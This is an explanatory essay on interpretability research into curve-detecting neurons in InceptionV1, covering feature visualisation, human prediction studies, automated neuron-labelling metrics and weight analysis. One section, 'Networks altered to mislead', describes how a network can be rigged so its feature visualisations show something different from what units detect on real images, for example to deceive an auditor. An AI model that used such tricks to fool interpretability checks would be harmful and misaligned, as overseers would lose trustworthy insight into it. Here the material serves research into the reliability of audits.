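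It also uses a variant of the method that starts from a photograph. For each neuron in mixed3a, the group multiplies the activation produced by the photograph by the weight connecting that neuron to neuron 379. It then optimises an image to excite the resulting combination of neurons. This image shows which properties of the photograph raised or lowered the activation of neuron 379. In the photographs that activated the neuron, these properties were mostly curves, some so subtle that a person sorting the photographs had missed them. The variant therefore works on ordinary activations as well as extreme ones, but the researcher still has to interpret an optimised image.

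### Predicting a neuron's response

If an optimised image shows what a neuron detects, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to new images. Borowski and colleagues tested this by asking ten people which of two photographs would activate a neuron in InceptionV1 more strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images for reference and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly activated the neuron. With no reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

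Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, and participants with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without.

One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such methods are meant to explain how a network responds to natural images. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to predict the network's behaviour on photographs, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether arcs or clocks activate a neuron, because participants can succeed just by matching clocks.

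For that question, a better test is whether people can predict how changing an image affects a neuron's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two versions of it, each partly covered by a 90×90-pixel square. In one version the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants recruited online had to choose the version that still activated the neuron strongly. They were split into five groups of 50. Four groups each saw a different kind of reference image, and the fifth saw none.

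| Experiment | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest images | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongest image | not tested | about 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered photographs | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In this test, optimised images and photographs each raised accuracy by about seven percentage points over having no reference images. A participant who ignored the neuron and chose the version that left the main object visible would have been right about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results. Mixing optimised images with photographs did not help, and neither did blurring all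 but the most important patch of each photograph.

These results count against the idea that optimised images are an especially good guide to causes, but they bear only indirectly on curve detectors. Zimmermann and colleagues drew their neurons from the 3×3 and pooling branches of InceptionV1, while the curve detectors of mixed3b are all in the 5×5 branch. The 90-pixel square was also too large. A neuron in mixed3b draws on at most 91 pixels in each direction, so the square can cover the rim, hands and numerals of a small clock together. Covering them one at a time would be a better test of which one matters.

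Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger version of the simpler task, choosing between two photographs. They tested 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs for reference, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised images helped less for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1.

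In those trials, one test photograph was among the strongest activators in ImageNet and the other among the weakest. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test harder by choosing less extreme photographs, at around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This is perhaps the most damaging result of the series, because the optimised images were almost useless even for photographs that activate the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others do. Units that people understood well in the easier version were not always understandable in the harder one.

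Testing people to find out which neurons these results apply to is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units they count in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data to help others build an automated measure, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced one in 2024. It replaces the participant with a program that picks whichever test image looks more like the reference images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes further measures, including "clarity", which is how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's examples, and compares them with human judgements. Such scores can be used to rank every neuron in a network. But they depend on how much the examples resemble one another, so nine photographs of clocks would score well even if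 the neuron detected curves rather than clocks.

### Networks altered to mislead

People might fail these tests because the images are hard to interpret. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines a more serious possibility, that a clear image could mislead people about what the neuron detects.

They first altered InceptionV1 so that a unit would respond to one thing in photographs and show another in its optimised image. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced by optimisation. This is easy, because an optimised image starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph. They then connected these three to a new unit A in a way that amounts to

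A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and A equals F. For an image in the course of optimisation, E is 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds only to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues could copy this circuit to give every unit in the last layer the image of a different unit, or a picture of the Mona Lisa. E made occasional mistakes, which lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use the trick to deceive an auditor who relied on optimised images.

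Their second method needs no classifier. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added to each unit a new component with a bias so negative that no photograph could activate it. Optimised images usually produce far higher activations than any photograph, high enough to switch on the new component, which then determines what the image looks like. The optimised images for all 512 units in the layer were almost identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

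Nobody has planted such a circuit in the InceptionV1 that the OpenAI group studied, but the second trick relies on a gap between optimised images and photographs that also exists in unaltered networks. Optimised images push a unit's activation well beyond the range that photographs produce, so the unit's behaviour at those levels may differ from its behaviour within that range.

### A check on an unaltered network

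Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They chose units in the last layer because each corresponds to one category, so it is clear what each should detect. If the optimised image for "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as those photographs do.

For each layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similar the activations for an optimised image were to those for photographs of the same category. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where the activations for an optimised image of a cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than the activations for photographs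 of aeroplanes or pizza were. It rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image might reasonably differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges and colours, but object that the mismatch continues into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. This is a strong objection to using last-layer images to explain how the network recognises cats, but a much weaker one to using an optimised image for a curve detector in mixed3b, which they did not test. An image can take an unusual route through the many layers before a category unit at the end of the network, whereas a neuron in mixed3b has only four layers before it. Arcs are also simple enough to draw, so researchers can check directly whether arcs not made by the optimiser activate the neuron.

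### What a maximum can prove

Better regularisers might fix some of these problems, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no method based only on extremes can be reliable in general. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, knows both values, and has to predict the activation for a new image. If they always guess the midpoint, their error is at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same two extremes on which the rule will be wrong by at least half the range. This holds even if they know that the unit belongs to a neural network.

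The filter for vertical edges shows why. With pixels between 0 and 9, its highest value is 27, for a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. Changing the weights in its left column from 1, 1 and 1 to 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 leaves its maximum and minimum values unchanged, and the same patch still gives the maximum. But for a patch that is black except for a 9 in the top left corner, the original filter gives 9 and the new one gives 25.2. The two filters have the same optimised image, even though the original detects edges and the new one is close to a detector of bright corners.

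The theorem rules out a guarantee that optimised images are reliable, but it doesn't establish how often they mislead in practice. A similar argument applies to any finite set of test images, including photographs, because without some assumption about the neuron, its activations for a thousand images imply nothing about its activation for the next one. Geirhos and colleagues find that prediction becomes possible if the researcher knows that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes. This is unlikely to help with the curve detectors, whose activation can jump after a barely perceptible change to a drawn curve. The weights are a more promising source of knowledge, and for the two filters they would settle the question at once.

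### One line of evidence among several

People who use feature visualisation had conceded much of this before the critique appeared. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". *Zoom In* lists optimised images as one of seven lines of evidence about curve detectors. The OpenAI group's longer study says nothing can replace looking at how a neuron responds to real images.

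Geirhos and colleagues similarly suggest using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods. They add that this may not be enough, because people can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

Combining methods gives more protection when they fail for different reasons. Photographs mislead when two things usually occur together, and optimised images mislead when a neuron behaves differently outside its normal range, so it would take two separate accidents for both methods to suggest curves when the neuron detected something else. The human experiments measured how well people predict a neuron's behaviour from reference images alone. Their results count against the many publications that present only a single optimised image and a label, but not against this argument, because the OpenAI group did not rely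 on reference images alone.

### From one image to many

Most of the experiments so far tested the 2017 method. Work from 2025 and 2026 changes the constraint on the image, what the image is meant to excite, or both.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, optimise images under a constraint called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. MACO fixes the strength of each pattern and lets the optimisation change only how the patterns line up, which keeps fine-grained static from building up. For a given photograph, they find the six neurons that contributed most to the network's decision and optimise an image to excite all six. They then check whether the network assigns this image to the same category as the photograph.

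For the convolutional network ResNet-50, it did so for 92% of the images. For a vision transformer, a network that does not rely on convolutional layers, the figure was only 11%. It rose to 99% when Yamauchi and colleagues optimised images for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed signals, instead of for neurons. ResNet-50 did well partly because the six neurons were chosen for their contribution to that category, but the transformer result shows that optimised images can fail the test. In convolutional networks, at least, optimised images preserve much of the information on which the final decision depends, though the test does not measure whether a person can read that information.

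Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the method to the human brain. They used the activations of a related network, Inception V3, to predict brain activity, optimised images to excite particular brain regions according to this model, and showed the images to people in a scanner. Predicting that an optimised image will excite its target is riskier for a brain region than for a neuron in a network. The program can measure the neuron's activation at every step, but it has no access to the brain, so the region might not have responded to the images.

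Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that looking for a single best image is a mistake. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable exact sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is unlikely and atypical. Similarly, the image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) can be very unlike the images that normally activate a neuron. They also point out that the regulariser is a hidden assumption about what images look like, so the result reflects the preferences of whoever chose the penalty as well as the properties of the neuron.

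They propose to describe a neuron or feature by a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation it produces. Of all the distributions with a certain average activation, they choose the one that differs least from p, which turns out to be

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where β depends on the average activation required and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of images contain no arc and give an activation of 0, 9% contain a faint arc and give 2, and 1% contain a clear arc and give 5. With β = 1, the share with clear arcs rises from 1% to about 49%, while the share without arcs falls to about 30%. A larger β shifts the balance further towards clear arcs. The researcher can therefore see how the images change with the level of activation, which a single optimum cannot show him.

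In practice, nobody can list all natural images with their probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by gradually removing noise, and push each step towards a higher activation. They tested this on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, not on InceptionV1 neurons. For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly the images shared a meaning, without knowing which method had produced them. The average human rating was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO.

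That is a large difference for images that activated the features about equally strongly. But the raters did not have to predict anything, so the experiment shows only that the images seem to share a meaning, not that this meaning is correct. A diffusion model produces realistic pictures for any feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural. The blind ratings also left out real photographs, which had done at least as well as optimised images in every experiment with human participants since 2020.

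## Showing a neuron real images and drawn curves

Some of the OpenAI group's tests required sorting images by hand, so the group ran the most laborious ones on a single neuron, 379, which is one of the ten main curve detectors in mixed3b. The group expected the same ideas to apply to the other nine. Photographs show how the neuron responds to the kind of image the network normally receives, and drawings let a researcher change one property of a curve while keeping the others fixed.

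### From silence to the strongest response

Neuron 379 is active at only about 11% of positions, and its average value before the ReLU is about −200. Above zero, the values follow an exponential distribution: the number of cases falls by the same factor with each equal increase in value, so strong activations are extremely rare. The group used values from before the ReLU because the ReLU turns both −1 and −1,000 into 0, which hides how close an inactive neuron was to activating.

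It then drew random images from every level of this distribution and laid them out in order.

| Value before the ReLU | What the images typically show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the one in the neuron's optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
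| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the neuron's preferred orientation |

Most surprisingly, the last row shows that a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the neuron more than having no curve at all does. "Detects curves" is therefore too broad a description, but a researcher who saw only the top row would miss this. Some neurons in the brain behave similarly. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) screened 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through computer models of monkey visual neurons. It collected both the most and the least activating images because the most activating ones alone would have captured only half of the range over which such neurons operate.

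### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The best-known warning against relying on a neuron's strongest examples comes from a text model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date, and in novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have been confident in a description that the other two contradicted.

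The neuron was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, and in 80% of cases both saw a pattern, compared with 14% for ten random sentences. But they saw patterns just as often for arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and across four collections of sentences they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to be near neighbours, which resemble one another whether or not the neuron encodes what they share. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

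Sampling images across the whole range of activation removes part of this problem. If ten extreme images resembled one another only by chance, we would not expect the resemblance to fade gradually as the activation falls. For neuron 379 it does fade gradually, from clear curves to flawed curves to no curves.

Even a gradual change may be specific to one dataset, as another result from BERT shows. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation and counted common words in each. Within any one dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, so some of the patterns are general, but most of those visible in one dataset are not. They advise repeating such tests on several datasets. The OpenAI group took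 its photographs of curves from ImageNet alone, and its drawings are valuable partly because they serve as a second dataset with quite different peculiarities.

### Eight hundred photographs sorted blind

To measure the apparently gradual change, one member of the group sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. He had chosen the same number at random from each 100-unit band of activation. In a simple random sample of 800, about 712 would not have activated the neuron at all, and very few of the other 88 would have activated it strongly.

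One researcher labeled each image in one of four ways. A "curve" had roughly the neuron's preferred orientation and crossed most of the image. An "imperfect curve" had at least one serious flaw, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45° away from the preferred orientation, and an "unrelated" image had no curve. The group found that the neuron's activations separated the labels cleanly, with images labeled "curve" at the top of the activation range.

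The match was incomplete, as many photographs that activated the neuron had received neither of the first two labels. The task also became harder after hundreds of curves, because the labeller began to see afterimages and could not tell whether a faint curve was really in the photograph. He labelled the photographs without seeing the activations, so he could not use them to favour the hypothesis. But he was the only labeller and had studied this neuron for months. A second labeller would have shown how much the result depends on his idea of an imperfect curve.

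### Which activations should count

Each band contributed the same number of photographs, so the group had to weight the results to describe the neuron's overall behaviour. The obvious choice is to weight each band by how often it occurs. Strong activations are then too rare to see on the graph, and most images labelled as curves fall where the neuron is inactive or barely active, so the neuron appears to miss nearly all curves.

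This could happen even with a perfect detector. Suppose that 1,000 positions out of a million contain a clear curve at the right orientation, and that the neuron responds strongly to all of them and is silent at 890,000 others. If the labeller mistakenly sees a curve at 1% of the silent positions, he adds 8,900 false curves, and the neuron appears to have found 1,000 curves out of 9,900, or about 10%.

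A precision-recall curve is the usual way to assess a detector. It shows how precision, the share of detections that are correct, changes with recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds, as the threshold moves. The group did not publish one because recall would have depended mainly on cases where the neuron did not fire strongly, and so on labelling errors. That is a good reason to distrust the recall figure, but it means that the photographs provide no estimate of how many curves the neuron misses.

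The group instead weighted each activation by its contribution to the expected value. If p(a) is the probability density of activation a, the average activation is

E[a] = ∫ a p(a) da,

and each level of activation contributes a·p(a) to it. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, so an activation of 200 has twice the immediate effect of an activation of 100, and an activation of 0 has none.

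For an exponential distribution, the share of active cases that exceed t times the average active value is e⁻ᵗ, and these cases contribute (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ of the total activation. Cases above three times the average are 5% of active cases but contribute 20% of the total, while those below the average are 63% of active cases and contribute 26%. The weighting therefore reflects strong responses without making the result depend on them alone. The group considers it conservative, since strong activations may matter even more wherever the network pools and keeps only the largest value.

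By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's activation. The group regards this as consistent with a curve detector and attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. These surely account for some of it, given the afterimages, but 45% is a lot to attribute to them, and it could include a second function that operates only at low activations. The result is better evidence that the neuron responds mainly to curves than that it responds only to curves.

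### Separating curves from clocks

Neither the sorting nor the weighting shows which part of a photograph activated the neuron. The neuron's activation on a photograph of a clock is a single number, which could come from the rim or the numerals. To find the source, the group used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among the inputs that caused it.

Before the ReLU, the value of a neuron in mixed3b is a weighted sum of the activations in mixed3a,

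z = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ,

where each i is one neuron at one position within the filter, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant called the bias. The attribution to input i is the product wᵢaᵢ. Both factors matter, because a large weight contributes nothing if the input is silent, and a strongly active input contributes nothing if its weight is zero.

Suppose that a clock activates only three inputs. One responds to the rim, with activation 50 and weight 4, one to the hands, with activation 30 and weight −1, and one to the numerals, with activation 40 and weight 0.5. With a bias of −100,

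z = −100 + 200 − 30 + 20 = 90.

Without the numerals, the value would be 70 and the neuron would still fire, but removing the rim instead would lower the value to −110 and stop the neuron from firing. In this example the clock activates the neuron because of its rim, although the hands and numerals appear in every photograph of a clock.

The real neuron involves 6,400 products, one for each of mixed3a's 256 neurons at each of the 25 positions in a 5×5 filter. The group combined these products into one optimised image for each photograph. The images showed curves, even for many photographs where the labeller had missed them, so the group concluded that it had not been misled by spurious correlations and that the neuron sometimes detects curves better than a person does.

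The evidence against clocks is strong, because the attribution sum is unlikely to miss a cause of the neuron's activation. (The sum is slightly inexact for this neuron, since Szegedy and colleagues placed a set of 1×1 filters with its own ReLU between mixed3a and the 5×5 filters.) The claim of superhuman detection is weaker. The group looked for hidden curves after the labels had failed to match, using a method that emphasises whatever the neuron has large weights for. If those inputs respond to curves, the picture may make a slight bend look like a clear arc. The group also used the absolute values of the products, so a curve in the picture may have raised or lowered the activation. A fairer test would be to show new labellers the original photographs with an arc traced either where the attribution places it or somewhere else, and ask them which tracing fits.

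### Turning and drawing curves

Neuroscientists have long tested neurons with simple artificial stimuli, such as spots of light and moving bars. They plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus to get a tuning curve. As *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains, a flat tuning curve means that the neuron does not encode the property, and a peak means that it is selective for a particular value. The method's weakness is that someone must first guess which property matters. For neuron 379, the photographs had already suggested two properties, orientation and curvature.

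The group first used real images, recording the response of every main curve detector in mixed3b as it rotated them. Each neuron's tuning curve was a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. Rotation is a useful control because it keeps the image's contents the same. If a neuron had been responding to the numerals on a clock face regardless of their angle, its response would not have fallen as the image turned.

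Rotating the clock photograph cannot change the curve's radius or remove the clock, so the group drew its own arcs, varied their orientation and curvature, and plotted the neuron's response to each combination as a heat map. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The drawings that activated it most had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the optimised image. Filling in the shapes or colouring them made little difference, and the neuron responded to a wide range of radii. This is the most direct evidence for causality and generality, since a plain arc has no hands, numerals or background.

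The drawings can push the neuron to a response of 24 standard deviations, well beyond its ordinary range, where it might behave differently. Optimised images have the same drawback. Testing fainter arcs that produce only ordinary activations would help. The photographs partly address the problem, because flawed curves in them produce weak responses, much as one would expect from the drawings.

The heat map is triangular because the neuron responds to tightly curved arcs over a wider range of orientations than to flat ones. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through 14° if its radius is 240 pixels, 57° if it is 60, and 115° if it is 30. A tighter arc is therefore more likely to include the orientation the neuron responds to most strongly, and a full circle always includes it.

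### Rounding off an angle

The neuron also responds weakly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. It might therefore respond to any shape with a boundary at the right orientation, not only arcs. The group could not draw every possible shape, so it chose angles, which have two straight arms and a corner instead of a bend.

The heat map for angles showed two lines. Along each, one arm of the angle matched the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the lines met, which is where the whole angle most resembled that curve. The group then drew a series of shapes in which the corner gradually rounded into an arc. The strongest response rose at every stage, and the area between the two lines filled in.

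This result is convincing because a neuron that detected corners would have responded less as the corner disappeared, and one that detected only the direction of the arms would have changed little. Neuron 379 seems to add up evidence from pieces of boundary, each at the angle it would have on the curve. That explains why it responds to edges without assuming it has a second function, but other shapes with many of the same pieces, such as spirals, should also activate it.

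### Findings that fit less well

The triangle in the heat map breaks up into thin wisps because the neuron is sensitive to barely perceptible changes in a curve. The group found the same sensitivity in edge detectors as early as conv2d1, so it is not limited to curves. This sensitivity makes a tuning curve based on one drawing per angle unreliable, since a slightly different drawing might have given a much lower value.

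The result also depends on how responses to several drawings are summarised. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar test to curve detectors in vision transformers, plotting the highest activation at each angle across all positions and curvatures. This finds the preferred angle even if the detector is fragile, but it hides the fragility because one well-placed arc is enough for a high value. Plotting the average or the share of arcs detected next to the maximum would show both the preferred angle and the fragility.

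The combing in the neuron's optimised images, short lines perpendicular to the curve, also has no agreed explanation. One possibility is that real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the minute marks on a clock. The lines might also help to detect fur or increase the contrast with the curve, or they might be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The group found combing in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Combing complicates the contrast between curves and clocks because a clock's minute marks may add to the response, although the plain arcs show that the neuron does not need them.

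The third difficulty is that the ten detectors together leave gaps in the orientations they cover. The group compared them using radial tuning curves, which plot orientation around a circle and activation as distance from the centre, so each neuron looks like a petal. Unlike the curve detectors in mixed3a, those in mixed3b have no weaker second petal on the opposite side. But the petals leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36° apart, so no curve would be more than 18° from the nearest neuron's preferred orientation. The gaps therefore come from uneven spacing, not a shortage of neurons.

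In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested these neurons again with drawn curves. They also describe the neurons' coverage as coarse, with gaps, and report that features spread over several neurons fill most of those gaps. Nick Cammarata worked on both this study and the original, so this is not a fully independent replication. The family claim is at best approximately true of the ten main detectors.

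### What a good score for a label means

Studying every neuron this closely would take too long, so several recent methods automate the work by proposing a label for each neuron and scoring how well the label fits. The score can mislead in the same way as a hand-picked set of photographs.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the first three activate the neuron. The table compares three possible scores.

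| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at strongly activating images amounts to using the first score, which cannot rule out "animal" because every activating image shows an animal. The second score cannot rule out "dog". Only the last, intersection over union, singles out "pet". The strongest photographs for neuron 379 fit "curve" as well as they fit "curve of this orientation", and only the silent and negative cases show that "curve" is too broad.

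Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by replacing correct labels with ones that were too narrow or too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only five did: intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. A common shortcut for sampling across the activation range, which combines the most activating inputs with a few random ones, failed.

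The activation rate that Ji and colleagues use to verify their descriptions is a version of the second score. Their method crops each photograph to the region that excited the neuron, groups the crops, and picks two labels for each group from a list of about 3,000 common words. On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%. It fell to 82% without the grouping, 78% without the initial selection of neurons, and 46% without grouping, selection or verification. The average rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which the image generator draws badly.

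These results show that the method works well against labels that are simply wrong, but a label that is too narrow can also score well. If a neuron detects curly coats, "poodle" might score as high as "curly dense coat". The method is an automatic version of drawing arcs, while sorting the activating photographs by hand catches labels that are too broad. The two tests of neuron 379 are therefore more informative together than either is alone.

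A language model can also revise the label based on the results. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, give the model a list of labels with their scores and ask for a better one. An image generator then produces five pictures of the proposed concept, and the neuron's average activation for them becomes the label's score. The cycle repeats ten times. In one case this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". For 100 neurons in ResNet-50, a picture of the chosen concept activated the neuron more strongly than an ordinary image did about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method.

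This measure, called AUC, is one of the measures that failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report correlation, which passed. Across photographs, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well the photograph matched its label was only about 0.08 for their method and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. A low correlation is partly expected, because most photographs do not contain the concept and a second model has to estimate the match. Still, the labels with a correlation of 0.08 had an AUC of 0.97, which alone would make them seem much more complete than they are.

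Both methods concentrate on layers near the end of the network, where the features have everyday names. Their image generators take text instructions, which are a poor way to specify an arc of radius 60 at a particular orientation. For early layers, a program that draws the arc exactly is simpler and better.

### How many images a label needs

A label may also score highly because of the particular images used. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat choosing a label as machine learning in reverse, since it involves finding a label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. They can therefore use machine learning theory to bound how far a score on a sample is likely to be from the true score.

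If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

for every label at once, where |C| is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of images. With 1,000 labels, 50,000 images and a confidence of 95%, r is about 0.01. The label with the highest score in the sample is then at most 2r, or two percentage points, worse than the best label on the list. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

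Rare concepts are much harder to test. If the score is instead the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, only those images count towards n. A concept found in one photograph in 1,000 leaves 50 of the 50,000, and r rises to about 0.33, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Accuracy avoids this problem but is a poor measure for rare concepts, because a label that applied to no images would agree with a neuron that rarely activates nearly all the time. Clear arcs at one orientation are rare in photographs, which is another reason to draw them.

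The guarantee covers only images from the same source as the sample. If curves and clocks nearly always appeared together in that source, both labels would score well no matter how many photographs one used, and the theorem would not show which of the two made the neuron fire.

Yan and colleagues also measure stability, or whether a different sample would have produced the same label. They draw 100 new samples from the original images, with replacement, and label the neuron again using each one. They then build a set of labels, starting with the most frequent and adding others until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A correct label left out of the set could have been chosen in at most five runs, which is unlikely if the method usually chooses it.

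For ResNet-50, the most common label accounted for 67% of the runs on average with CLIP-Dissect and 79% with Network Dissection, an older method that compares activations with hand-labelled regions of images. Covering 90% of the runs took an average of 3.1 labels with CLIP-Dissect and 2.1 with Network Dissection. Stability depended heavily on the network. With Network Dissection, the most common label accounted for 91% of the runs for a vision transformer but only 28% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. These figures may be optimistic because the probability calculation treats the runs as independent, but all 100 reuse the same original photographs. A collection with too many clocks, for example, would affect every run.

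## Reading the weights, rebuilding the detector and switching neurons off

Every test so far has depended on the researcher's choice of images, so a biased set could distort the results. A neuron's weights provide a check without this problem, because they are the same whichever images the researcher picks. If neuron 379 detected clocks, for example, we would expect it to have large weights from neurons that respond to numerals or clock hands.

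A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neuron at the other end detects. In the first layer this is easy because the inputs are pixels. For later layers, Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compare the problem to reading computer code without knowing what the variables stand for. He put his group's coverage of early vision at about 80%, so roughly a fifth of the neurons in those layers still had no reliable description.

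### From edges to curves

The path to a curve detector starts in conv2d0 with Gabor filters, each of which responds to an edge at one angle with one particular side bright. They tend to come in pairs with opposite weights. The 3×3 filter for vertical edges gives 27 when the left side is bright, and its negative gives 27 when the right side is bright. A neuron in conv2d1 with a weight of 1 from each therefore responds to the edge with an activation of 27 whichever side is bright.

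The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 combine these edges across neighbouring positions into lines and small curves. About a quarter of the layer's neurons detect lines. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the long study of neuron 379, also describes two kinds of curve detector in this layer. "Concentric curve" neurons respond to several nested arcs, which may be why later detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. "Combed edge" neurons respond to a line with short lines sticking out of it, and they contribute to the combing in the optimised images of later curve detectors.

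Line and small-curve detectors in conv2d2 feed the early curve detectors in mixed3a, which, together with line detectors, feed the ten full curve detectors in mixed3b. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, points out that at every stage a neuron has positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of the shape it detects.

### The weights between two curve detectors

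The weights between an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full one in mixed3b form a 5×5 grid, with one weight for each position of the early detector. Olah and colleagues found that when both detectors respond to arcs bulging upwards, the large positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. This simplified version uses invented numbers.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
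|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arc because any short piece of a long curve is a slight curve at a similar angle. An arc that passes through the right part of the grid activates the early detector at all five positions with a weight of 4. If each activation is 10, they contribute 200 in total. A straight line along row 2 might activate the early detector only weakly, say at 4, and it also passes through two negative weights, so it contributes only 40. This fits the weak response to straight edges found using the drawings.

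The arrangement of the weights also helps to rule out the possibility that the neuron responds to any curly texture, such as fur. Such a neuron would need positive weights from early curve detectors all over the grid, because the position of each curl would not matter. The positive weights instead lie along a single arc, as one would predict for a neuron that detects one continuous curve.

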